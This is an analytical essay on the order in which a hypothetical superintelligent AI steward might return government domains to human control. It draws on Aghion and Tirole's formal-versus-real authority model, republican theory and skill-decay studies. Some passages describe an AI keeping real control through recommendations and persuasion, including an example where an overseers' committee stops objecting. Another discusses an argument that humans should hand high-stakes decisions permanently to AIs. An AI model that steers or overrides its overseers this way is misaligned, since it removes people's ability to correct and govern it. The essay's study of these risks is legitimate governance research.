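# Which areas of government an AI steward should hand back to humans first

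## What it means for an AI steward to return a domain

An AI steward is a hypothetical superintelligent system that makes most of the important public decisions on humanity's behalf, under a mandate from humans. The scenario assumes that the steward is aligned, meaning that it actually tries to serve the people it governs, and that the arrangement is temporary. At some point the steward starts to return its powers to human institutions, one area of government at a time, and someone has to choose which areas come first. Each area, such as schools or banking, is called a domain, and the return of decision-making to humans is called a handback.

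Three criteria help determine which domains to return first. Stakes are how much people lose if humans govern a domain worse than the steward would. Reversibility is how fully, quickly and easily anyone can undo a mistake, or the handback itself. Separability is how far a domain's results depend on decisions made within it rather than elsewhere. A cautious planner would begin with domains where little is at stake, mistakes are easy to repair and results depend little on other domains. Few domains meet all three conditions, though, and success in one that does may be little evidence of whether humans can run an army or a banking system.

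No such steward exists, and there seems to be no literature on the order in which one should return powers to humans. The evidence therefore comes from analogies with economic models of organizations, transfers of power between human authorities, and research on skill and on cascading failure. These analogies tend to be limited for the same reason, which is that in the human cases the party giving up power was not vastly more capable than the party receiving it.

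Two earlier proposals resemble this scenario. Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) sketches a mildly superhuman system that would restrain dangerous technologies while people worked out what they wanted from more powerful AI. Its mandate would expire within 200 years, but it would then cede control to a more intelligent AI, so humans would never get the decisions back. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a superintelligent authority with a constitutional mandate for specified tasks, which humans can override and must periodically reauthorize. Lower levels of government keep all powers they have not expressly delegated. Rost finds that even this modest version, assuming it is aligned, fails four of six tests of good government because of the gap in ability between governor and governed. A steward with a far wider mandate would presumably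 do no better, which is one argument for making it temporary.

### Trust and decisions

*Handoff*, a reference entry that Cleo Nardo last edited in August 2026, defines a handoff as humans granting AIs a position of trust, decision-making, or both. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes the two. Humans hand off trust when they let AI systems become able to do them great harm and rely on the systems not to. They hand off decisions when the systems decide on their own, or when a human formally approves each decision but in practice accepts whatever the system recommends.

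Kokotajlo compares the second case to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. He also takes an example from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. In July 2028 of that scenario, a human oversight committee still has the legal power to command an army of superintelligences. Each time the committee objected, the AI patiently explained why the objection was wrong and the members came to agree, and they have since stopped objecting.

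Commenters on the essay found the terms vague. One pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all chose to, yet nobody would normally say that the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them. Kokotajlo accepts that both kinds of handoff come in degrees. The objection is weaker against the idea of handing off decisions, because an observer can at least ask whose view best predicts the outcome.

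When a steward returns domains one at a time, humans regain decisions but still have to trust the steward. It can return school curricula, for example, and remain just as able to overpower everyone. That dependence lasts until late in the process, and perhaps until humans hold the means of force and the infrastructure on which the steward runs.

### Why a steward would give power back

A governing AI could hand decisions back in four circumstances. It might conclude that the original handoff was a mistake by human standards, because too few people had agreed to it or the dangers that justified it were smaller than they had seemed. It might finish a limited job, such as ending a period of acute danger, and step back before the next phase. It might find that going further would require greater capabilities or action in unfamiliar conditions, and that it could not vouch for its own trustworthiness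 in either case. Or it might discover that its values were wrong, or that bad values were spreading among AI systems, and still be honest enough to stand down.

These reasons call for different kinds of handback. A steward that has finished its job can take years to return its domains and stay ready to step in if one of them fails. But one that has found a flaw in its own values should move quickly and keep no veto, because its judgement about when to step in is now suspect. Asking which domain to return first makes most sense when there is no hurry, as the scenario assumes.

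All four are reasons to keep parliaments, ministries and courts in existence during the stewardship. That may not be enough, because an institution can still exist formally while the people in it lose the ability to govern.

Some people think the important domains should not come back to humans at all. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems could exceed people in virtue, intellect and speed, and that rapid technological change will demand hard decisions faster than humans can make them. The essay argues that leaving humans in charge with AI advisers would not capture the benefit, because people would ignore the advice where it departed most from their habits, for instance on the suffering of wild animals or the welfare of digital minds. It compares a human veto to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. In response to the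 objection that a handoff disenfranchises people, it argues that voters already hand power to representatives and that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. Under the proposal, AI systems must first show that they are aligned, have stable preferences and decide well when less is at stake, and an early handoff should leave humans a legal way to take back control.

Someone could accept all of that and still care about the order of return. The argument concerns high-stakes decisions, so it gives little reason to withhold control of parks from the people who use them. The order also matters because a legal way to take back control is worth having only if somebody can govern afterwards.

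### Four levels of return

"Returning" a domain can mean four different things:

1. Humans advise. They study a question and make a recommendation, and the steward decides.
2. Humans decide, but the steward may veto a decision before it takes effect.
3. Humans decide and act without asking. The steward keeps a right of re-entry, which is the power to take the domain back.
4. Humans decide finally, and the steward has no legal way back in.

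Advice is the lowest level of the scale, and a domain where humans can only advise has not really been returned. A European Union procedure shows how little a right to object can achieve. As Rost describes it, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft EU law belongs at a lower level of government. If the objections reach a third of the votes, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it unchanged. Objections first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve parliaments opposed a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but it cited a lack of support among national governments in the Council rather than the parliaments' objections. Humans advising a steward would be in a weaker position, because they would have nothing like the Council to fall back on.

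A veto, a right of re-entry and a final return differ largely in how much the steward loses by overruling people. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economic model of who controls decisions inside firms, includes an arrangement called contingent delegation. A subordinate starts projects without permission, and the superior can stop one afterwards, but loses something by doing so. She therefore intervenes only when she would lose more by letting the project run. The paper's political example is a president whose authority a legislature can remove only through impeachment. The arrangement is close to a late veto if the superior loses nothing by intervening, and it gives the subordinate the final say if she would lose too much ever to intervene.

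An AI steward that has returned a domain should have to meet a condition before taking it back, such as a public finding of serious harm, a court's consent or a fixed delay. Impeachment similarly restricts a legislature's power to remove officials, but outside institutions make the legislature follow that procedure. A superintelligence would meet the condition only if it chose to honour its mandate.

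A final return has the same weakness. Rost applies a standard from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it *could* interfere at will, even if it never does. By that standard, a domain is not fully free while the steward still has the means to retake it. Rost also cites Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Roman dictators had a six-month limit, lived among people who expected them to leave, and faced consequences if they stayed. A steward might face none of those pressures, so whether a return is final depends mostly on the steward's alignment.

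### Legal authority and actual control

A steward can permanently return a domain to humans in law and still control its decisions. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority", and they attribute the gap between them to information. In their model, one party holds formal authority and another makes proposals. Either can learn what the options would lead to, but learning takes effort. Because some options are very bad, a decision-maker who has learned nothing does better to approve the proposal than to guess.

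Suppose humans now hold formal authority over a domain and the steward makes the proposals. In the model's terms, the humans' expected payoff is

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

Here *B* is the value to humans of their own best option, *E* is the chance that they become informed, and *g*(*E*) is the burden on them of becoming informed. *e* is the chance that the steward is informed, and *α* is the share of *B* that humans can expect from the option the steward prefers, which measures how well the two agree. The first part of the sum covers cases in which humans know enough to choose for themselves, and the second covers cases in which they don't and sign off on the steward's choice.

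The benefit of a little more human study is (1 − *αe*)·*B*. For illustration, if a human agency is informed half the time (*α* = 0.5) and its preferred option delivers 70 per cent of what the public could have had (*e* = 0.7), the benefit is 0.65*B*. If a steward is practically always informed and delivers 95 per cent, the benefit falls to 0.05*B*, a thirteenth as much. The more able and better aligned the steward is, the less reason people have to inform themselves, and the more of the domain it continues to run through its recommendations. If humans are informed in one case out of ten, they decide only one case out of ten, whatever authority the statute gives them.

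Signing the proposals of a steward that agrees with you 95 per cent of the way makes outcomes only a little worse, but it also means the handback has changed almost nothing. Good results in that domain are still the steward's, so they cannot show that humans are ready for the next domain. The model also leaves out civic duty and the wish to govern oneself for its own sake, both of which would lead people to study more than the formula implies.

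Overload and urgency both widen the gap between formal and real authority. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with too many matters to supervise learns less about each and approves more proposals without examining them. A legislature that regained twenty domains in one year would be in that position, which is a reason to return them in stages regardless of the risk in any single domain. A short deadline has the same effect because it leaves less time to investigate before signing. A school board can spend a year on a history syllabus, while a grid operator has only seconds to respond to a sudden fault.

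Telling the steward to stop making recommendations would only partly help. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for a president who makes every decision personally on the basis of an AI's briefings. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, makes a similar point about companies: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers formally approve the decisions. Park also compared versions of an open-weight language model from before and after alignment training, and found the aligned version much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to. Commercial chatbots are a poor stand-in for a steward, which might be far more flexible. Still, people who want an option the steward is biased against may have to develop it themselves.

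*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about research teams, counts human approval as substantive only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. A test for handing back a domain could use the same criteria and also require a record of how often humans overrode recommendations and what happened next.

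### Who receives a domain

To return a domain, an AI steward has to hand it to voters directly, a legislature, an expert body or a locality. The principle of subsidiarity, as Rost sets it out, favours the lowest level that can do the job effectively, and also values self-government in its own right. This suggests giving towns and regions the decisions whose effects stay local.

How much control humans regain also depends on who receives the domain. When many people share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate, and in Aghion and Tirole's model this usually strengthens whoever makes the proposals. Putting bank capital rules to a referendum of ten million voters might therefore leave the steward with more control than giving them to a committee of twelve. Expert bodies are also hard to oversee, though less so than the steward. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We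 Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law because it already governs agencies that know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them. Central banks show that such oversight can work, since legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them.

Six domains serve as running examples. They differ widely on all three criteria.

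| Domain | Typical decisions | Likely recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Parks and land use | Where to build, what to leave open | Town councils, local votes |
| School curricula | What children learn, and when | School boards, education ministries |
| Public health | Vaccination, disease surveillance, quarantine | Health agencies answerable to a legislature |
| Electricity grid | New lines and plants, prices, balancing supply and demand | A technical operator under a regulator |
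| Banking and payments | Interest rates, bank supervision, settlement of payments | A central bank under legislative oversight |
| Police and armed forces | Patrol, arrest, defence, the use of force | Elected governments, with courts and legislatures as checks |

Each domain includes several decisions, and the steward can return them at different levels and to different bodies. For example, a town might get the final say over where a substation is built while the steward keeps balancing the load on the grid.

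## Stakes: what is lost if humans govern worse

The stakes of returning a domain depend on how much worse humans would run it than the steward, how much value is at risk each year, and how long the gap lasts. In symbols,

*S* = (*q*ₛ − *q*ₕ) · *V* · *T*

Here *V* is the achievable value per year, *q*ₛ and *q*ₕ are the shares of it that the steward and humans would deliver, and *T* is the number of years the gap lasts. Suppose a city's parks are worth up to $100 million a year to its residents. If the steward would deliver 95 per cent of that and a town council 75 per cent, and the gap lasts five years, the stakes are $100 million. Now suppose a payments system is worth up to $50 billion a year, and humans would deliver two percentage points less of that than the steward for one year. The stakes are then $1 billion, ten times those for the parks, even though the percentage gap is a tenth as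 large.

Humans may also improve with practice. If the parks gap starts at 20 points and halves every two years, the total loss is about $58 million, even if the council keeps the parks permanently. If the gap stays at 20 points, the loss grows for as long as the council runs them. The stakes can therefore be lower in an area where people start far behind the steward but learn fast than in one where they start close behind and don't improve.

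Importance is separate from stakes and means how much it matters who makes a decision, apart from how good the decision is. Balancing supply and demand on the electricity grid has high stakes, because a blackout can kill, but little importance, because few people mind who does it. Choosing what schools teach about a country's civil war may have low stakes and great importance. Even if two syllabuses served pupils equally well, many parents would object to an outside authority choosing between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between defending democracy instrumentally, by its results, and intrinsically, by values in the method itself.

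### Why the stakes are hard to measure

The gap is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Records from before the stewardship show how humans ran schools and hospitals, but under conditions that no longer hold. Rost points out two further obstacles. A superintelligent authority changes the world it governs, so it is hard to work out what would have happened without it. It can also anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge it. People could look for better measures, but they may be unable to tell whether a measure captures what they value.

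Humans would probably rely on the steward's own estimate of how badly they would govern. An honest steward could still get this wrong, for instance by marking down a park that residents love because the steward would have designed it differently. Rost suggests restricting such an authority to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. By the same reasoning, the steward's estimate of how much worse humans would do deserves more trust for infant mortality than for the quality of a history syllabus.

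Early results can also understate the stakes, because a steward that still runs the other domains will prevent much of the damage. Suppose a town council allows houses on a flood plain, and a flood would do $100 million of harm if nobody responded. The steward runs the warnings, evacuation and hospitals and prevents 90 per cent of the harm. The loss is $10 million, so land use looks like a low-stakes domain. If humans later take over emergency services and prevent only half the harm, the same flood costs $50 million, even though the council's decisions are no worse. A council that expects the steward to limit the damage may also approve riskier building.

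A domain's stakes depend on which other domains humans already run, so planners have to estimate them again after each handover. Pilots can understate the stakes because the steward still runs the other domains and can quietly limit the harm from human errors. Planners would get a better estimate by considering how much harm an error would do if humans also ran the surrounding domains.

### Domains that look minor

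The average cost of mistakes can hide a rare catastrophe. A regional board that issues permits for biological laboratories, for example, deals mostly with ventilation, waste and parking. Suppose it handles 200 applications a year, humans would get 20 more of them wrong than the steward would, and each mistake costs $50,000 on average. The extra mistakes would cost $1 million a year, which is less than many towns spend on parks.

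Suppose human control also adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that starts an epidemic and costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, a hundred times the ordinary loss. But the board would have a 99.8 per cent chance of going twenty years without such an accident, and its record would then show only the ordinary loss of $1 million a year.

A board's clean record is weak evidence of safety, because thirty years without an accident are statistically compatible with a yearly risk of almost one in ten. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free years, or thirty such years from each of a thousand similar boards. The steward's support makes a clean record even less informative, because its disease surveillance might catch an escaped pathogen within days and turn a potential epidemic into a minor incident.

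Planners can't identify a domain's rare, catastrophic risks from its past losses, so they have to study how it could fail. They can often separate the decisions that carry those risks from the rest. For example, a human board could decide on ventilation and parking while the steward continued to license work on dangerous pathogens.

### The argument for starting with low stakes

The case for returning low-stakes domains first has three premises:

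1. Humans will make mistakes when they start governing again.
2. Early mistakes should be cheap.
3. Cheap mistakes teach people what costly ones would.

Bentham's Bulldog makes this argument with the roles reversed, requiring AI systems to prove themselves on low-stakes decisions first. Humans would judge how the AI systems did, but during a handback the most capable judge is the steward, which is also the one giving up power.

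Humans will probably make mistakes at first, at least in areas where officials and voters are out of practice. But the argument holds only if those mistakes are temporary. If humans will always run banks worse than the steward, returning banking last only postpones the loss, and there must be some other reason to return it at all. In some areas humans may do no worse even at the start. A good park, for example, is largely one that its users like, and they start with an advantage in knowing what they like.

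There is a good case for starting where mistakes do little total harm, but even a small total loss can fall heavily on a few people. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the example of a local council, which would dominate some of its residents if it had the power to discriminate against them. *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (Arneson, 2019) describes a society much like Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics even though every Catholic can vote. A council could do something similar with zoning, and the harm might barely show in a citywide total. Waiting to hand back more important areas also carries a risk, because people may be losing whatever ability they still have to run a central bank while they practise on parks.

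The weakest premise is that minor mistakes teach the same lessons as serious ones. Minor mistakes tend to be common, which helps because people see the results of many decisions. But people have less reason to learn when the stakes are low. By the logic of Aghion and Tirole's model, a committee with little to gain will research little and approve whatever the steward proposes. It might then make few errors but learn almost nothing. High-stakes decisions also tend to bring lobbying, deadlines and opponents, which a parks committee seldom faces.

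There is good reason for humans to make their first mistakes in low-stakes domains, but much less reason to expect those mistakes to prepare them for high-stakes ones.

### The charge of tokenism

Low-stakes domains may also be the ones where self-government matters least. A steward could return parks, then festivals and street names, and keep the police, the courts and the currency. People would still have little power over their lives, even with plenty to vote on. Returning minor areas first might also reduce the pressure to return the rest, since the steward could cite them as proof that the handback was under way.

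This objection assumes that stakes and importance rise together, but school curricula suggest that they often don't. Bentham's Bulldog gives a more extreme example, a proposed compromise in which humans would keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided how to use the rest of the universe, where nearly all the resources are. Compared with those resources, everything people now argue about in politics is low-stakes, yet few people would call control of it a token concession.

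Whether the objection succeeds in the ordinary case depends on why it matters who rules. Arneson, an instrumentalist, thinks a society should have whichever political system would produce the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. He imagines five people stranded on a steep mountain who have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced climbers, and the two novices demand an equal vote on the route. Arneson sides with the three, even when they impose their decision by force, because he thinks nobody has a right to a say that makes decisions worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

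One reply is that stakes this high would outweigh a weak right to take part, so the example can't show that no such right exists. Arneson responds with a case where the stakes are lower, a gentler slope with soft snow where a wrong route means broken bones or another night in the cold, and he still finds no right to a vote. If he is correct, people lose nothing valuable in itself when a steward keeps control of a domain, and tokenism isn't a serious complaint.

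But a badly placed playground does far less harm than a climbing accident, and the climbers all want the same thing, which is to get down alive. Much of government consists of choosing between aims, and someone can be skilled at finding routes without knowing which mountain to climb. Arneson himself grants that nobody knows how to test how well someone can identify what justice requires. According to Rost, the philosopher David Estlund raises the more basic objection that knowing better doesn't by itself give someone the right to be in charge, and he calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy."

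An instrumentalist could still prefer human government to the steward's. Arneson notes that expert rulers could pass better laws and still leave people with worse lives, because voting may encourage public spirit and a willingness to cooperate. The evidence for this effect is disputed. If it exists, the formula should count it as part of human performance, and it could shrink or reverse the gap in domains where many people take part.

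### Freedom under a reliable power

Pettit holds that the mere power to interfere with people is enough to dominate them, which makes the tokenism objection much stronger. He is most concerned with power over basic liberties, which include speaking, associating, moving house and managing one's own affairs. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) compares someone with such power to a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them at will. Pettit is writing about relations among people and their institutions, but his point also applies to an AI steward, because returning the parks would not reduce its power over the basic liberties.

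Pettit distinguishes three powers that let a state dominate its citizens. The state can prevent them from leaving, treat similar cases differently, or impose whatever uniform laws it chooses. His remedies include a secure right to leave, general rules upheld by independent courts, and elections backed by the freedom to contest decisions in court, in the media and on the street. A handback based on those remedies would start with courts, civil rights and lawmaking, and might leave parks until the end.

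These remedies would achieve less against a steward, however, than against a human government. Rost argues that republicans normally respond to domination by reforming institutions, which doesn't address the cause when the domination comes from a gap in ability. Returning the courts early would protect people from one another and from human officials more than from the steward.

Arneson also doubts that a perfectly reliable power makes anyone unfree in a way that matters much. He discusses a troll that lives under a bridge and could stop anyone from crossing, although everybody knows it never will. By Pettit's definition, the troll dominates the people who cross. Arneson thinks they still pass Pettit's "eyeball test", by which free people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Pettit thinks being under another's power is a reason for concern, however unlikely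 that power is to be used. This disagreement matters a great deal for an aligned steward, which resembles the troll in all but one respect. Arneson can assume the troll is reliable, but people would have to judge the steward's reliability from evidence.

Arneson then uses the goal of reducing domination to argue for nondemocratic rule. If only an unchecked government could stop private citizens from bullying one another, and it never abused its power, replacing it with a democracy would remove a harmless kind of domination and bring back a harmful one. This gives even someone who cares more about freedom than efficiency a reason to be slow about returning the police to human control.

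The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, instead holds that the central wrong is standing as an inferior to another person, and that only individual, natural persons can be anyone's superior. He thinks it is a category mistake to rank a citizen below a collective body, and the same would presumably hold for an AI system. Arneson adds that a society in which no citizen had any influence over political decisions could satisfy Kolodny's ideal, because it requires only that influence be equal.

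Taken at face value, Kolodny's view implies that people who were equally powerless under a steward might not be subordinate to anyone, unless some humans had special influence over the steward. Handing power back could make things worse by this standard, because it creates officials who hold power over their neighbours. The view therefore gives little reason to hurry, but a strong reason to care who receives each domain and whether everyone has an equal say in it.

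Self-government by millions of people also doesn't give each person full independence. Estlund describes democracy as a pattern of subjection in which each person is under the power of the citizens collectively. A voter who gets the parks back exchanges the steward's decisions for decisions made mostly by other voters. That may well be worth having, most clearly where people care who decides. The tokenism objection is therefore a good reason to choose, among domains with similar stakes, the ones that people most want to run themselves, so school curricula might come back before street lighting.

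## Reversibility: three things that may or may not be undone

Handing back a domain raises three separate questions about reversibility. Can people repair the mistakes they make in the domain? Can the steward, or anyone else, revoke the handback? If the steward keeps the domain longer, can a later handback make up for the delay?

The answers can differ within one domain. If a town council lets a developer fell an ancient wood, nobody can repair the mistake for centuries, even though the steward could take back control of land use the next day. A school board can replace a bad history syllabus within a year or two, but taking schools back would mean dismissing the board's elected members and could make the public distrust every later handback. Delaying the handback of parks probably does little harm, but if monetary policy is handed back twenty years late, there may be nobody left who has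 set an interest rate without the steward's help.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year examined when a society should hold off from a step it can't take back. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) gives a simple version. A society has to decide whether to develop a tract of wild land now or leave it wild and decide again later. Development is permanent. Nobody knows yet how much the land will be worth developed or wild, but everybody will know by the time of the second decision.

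Let *B*₀ be the later benefit if the land stays wild and *B*₁ the later benefit if someone develops it. A society that leaves the land wild can find out both values and then take the larger one. A society that fixes its later plan today has to go by averages. The option value is the difference between what the two can expect:

Average of max(*B*₀, *B*₁) − max(average of *B*₀, average of *B*₁)

This value can't be negative, because someone who waits for the information can still do whatever they would have done without it. Fisher describes it as the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. According to the OECD, it does require uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

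Option value doesn't always favour waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the value of the information gained. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the usual argument for staying flexible can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

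A handback differs from the land model in two ways. In the model, information arrives with time, but people would learn little about human competence by watching the steward govern. Humans would have to try governing. The model also makes only one of the two choices permanent. A final handback is permanent by design, but a long stewardship might become permanent too, if people forget how to govern. The best way to keep both choices open may be to return a domain early, with a right to take it back.

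### A two-period example

Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that humans are competent to run a domain. In each of two periods, competent humans would do 10 better than the steward, including any intrinsic value of self-government, and incompetent humans would do 20 worse. The first period shows whether they are competent. The expected value of human control in that period, relative to the steward's, is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

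If the steward has a right of re-entry, it takes the domain back from incompetent humans after the first period. The second period is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the total is +4. Without that right, the second period is worth −2 again and the total is −4, so a cautious planner would not return the domain.

Now suppose the steward waits for one period before returning anything, and people lose enough ability in the meantime that their chance of being competent falls to 0.3. The first period after the return is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11, and the second is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. The total is −8 even with a right of re-entry, so the delay has made the return no longer worthwhile.

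With these payoffs, handing an area back with a right of re-entry is worthwhile if the chance of competence is above one half, while a final return is worthwhile only if the chance is above two thirds. Delay could do lasting damage by lowering that chance from just 0.6 to 0.5, which would wipe out the expected gain from a return with a right of re-entry.

Two assumptions may overstate the value of the right of re-entry. One is that the first period always shows whether the humans are competent. If it showed this correctly only four times in five, the total would fall from 4 to 1.2. The other is that the harm stops when the steward steps back in, which is roughly true of a bad syllabus but not of damage that nobody can repair. If incompetent humans felled a forest, and its loss subtracted another 20 in the second period whoever was in charge, the total would be −4, the same as without a right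 of re-entry.

### How quickly people lose skills

Nobody has measured how fast a society forgets how to govern, so the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is only an illustration. The nearest evidence concerns individual workers who came to rely on machines. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the colon. The clinics used the system only on some days, and the study compares examinations done without it before and after its introduction. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a drop of six percentage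 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison, so busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) finds that studies of this kind don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

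A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients in the first period and 27.2 per cent in the last. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI.

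This is mildly reassuring for a handback, but the doctors in both countries kept performing colonoscopies throughout, whereas officials under a steward might stop doing their old jobs altogether.

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they spend much of each flight supervising a system that does the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulator test of 16 working Boeing 747 pilots with various automated aids switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, though only two ever practised with all the main aids off. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant navigation error. When the researchers secretly skewed a heading indicator,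 nine of the 16 worked out what was wrong.

Other studies found that the physical skills had suffered too. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor skills and that long-haul crews need more manual training or more short-haul flying. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres and found that their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline licence. The Flight Safety Foundation, which published the study, notes that the pilots believed they were still highly skilled.

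Governing is more like navigating and diagnosing faults than handling the controls, so the study by Casner and colleagues is the more worrying one for a planner. Gillen's result is a reason not to rely on officials' own confidence when deciding how long a handback can wait.

Research on complete disuse supports the same conclusion. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, revisits a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, long a standard reference. Tatel reports that earlier reviews agreed that people lose more skill the longer they go without using it, but relied mainly on gaps of days or weeks. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pools 1,344 results from 457 reports, including many with longer gaps. People lost half of their training gains after about six and a half months when the measure was accuracy, and after about 13 months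 when it was speed.

Those figures cover skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, so they are weak evidence of how fast a finance minister with twenty years' experience would forget how to draw up a budget. But *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* finds more decay on tasks that make greater mental demands, which suggests that budgeting skills would decay too.

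People can also relearn. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept the old finding that relearning is much faster than learning for the first time, but point out that it still takes time, which an emergency may not allow. A steward can give officials a year to prepare if it returns a domain on a published timetable, but not if it stands down abruptly because it has found a flaw in its own values.

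### People who never learned

If a stewardship lasts for decades, most of the people who take over will never have governed without it. They will have no old skills to lose, so what matters is whether people learn properly while a capable system is there to help.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants solved fraction problems with an AI assistant and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and the people who had used it solved 57 per cent of the remaining problems, against 74 per cent for the others. Part of that gap may exist because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but not those whose answers came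 from the AI. A second experiment screened participants with a test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent.

Experiments on longer or harder tasks found similar effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school pupils. Access to an AI tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48 per cent and lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17 per cent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly gave some of 52 software developers an AI assistant during a learning task. Those developers scored 17 per cent lower than the others when tested without it.

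The damage is not always so clear. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles and let some of them buy hints. Once the hints were gone, all the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those offered none. Scores with hints also overstated how well people later did alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like those of Liu, Bastani, and Shen and Tamkin don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

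How people use the help seems to matter a great deal. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had never had the assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. But in Bastani and colleagues' trial, a version of the tutor designed to guide pupils largely removed the harm. A steward that made people work through decisions themselves might therefore largely preserve the option of handing power back later, which delay would otherwise close off.

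### From skilled people to working institutions

None of these studies measured an institution. Part of a ministry's ability lies in its files, procedures and division of work, so it can lose its best people and still function. It can also fail with excellent staff. A central bank whose economists had all spent the stewardship practising on simulated crises would still be helpless if the steward held all the data, or if commercial banks had stopped expecting to obey the central bank. Voters and journalists need practice too, since someone has to notice a bad policy and remove the people responsible.

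Institutions might lose their ability more slowly than individuals, because they can train replacements, or more quickly, because so many parts have to work together. The evidence on doctors and pilots makes it reasonable to worry about delay, especially in domains where hardly anyone still makes decisions unaided. But a planner can't tell from that evidence whether the chance of competent government would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 or only to 0.58.

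### For and against a right of re-entry

If the steward keeps a right to take an area back, a failed handback does less damage. The steward can therefore return the area earlier, which leaves less time for human skills to fade. Human authorities have kept such rights when giving up power, as Britain did when it passed some provincial departments to Indian ministers in 1921.

The main practical objection is that people who expect a rescue may try less hard to avoid needing one. Ministers can also blame the steward afterwards, and opposition parties might spend their time persuading it to intervene instead of trying to win elections. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar happened in the Polish clinics, where constant AI support may have left doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. They also cite an experiment in which physicians reading mammograms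 detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. This evidence is thin and concerns doctors, whose careers and reputations are at stake in a different way from ministers'. But even a small effect could matter. In the two-period example, if a safety net made officials careless enough to cut the chance of competence from 0.6 to 0.5, it would cancel the whole gain from returning the domain.

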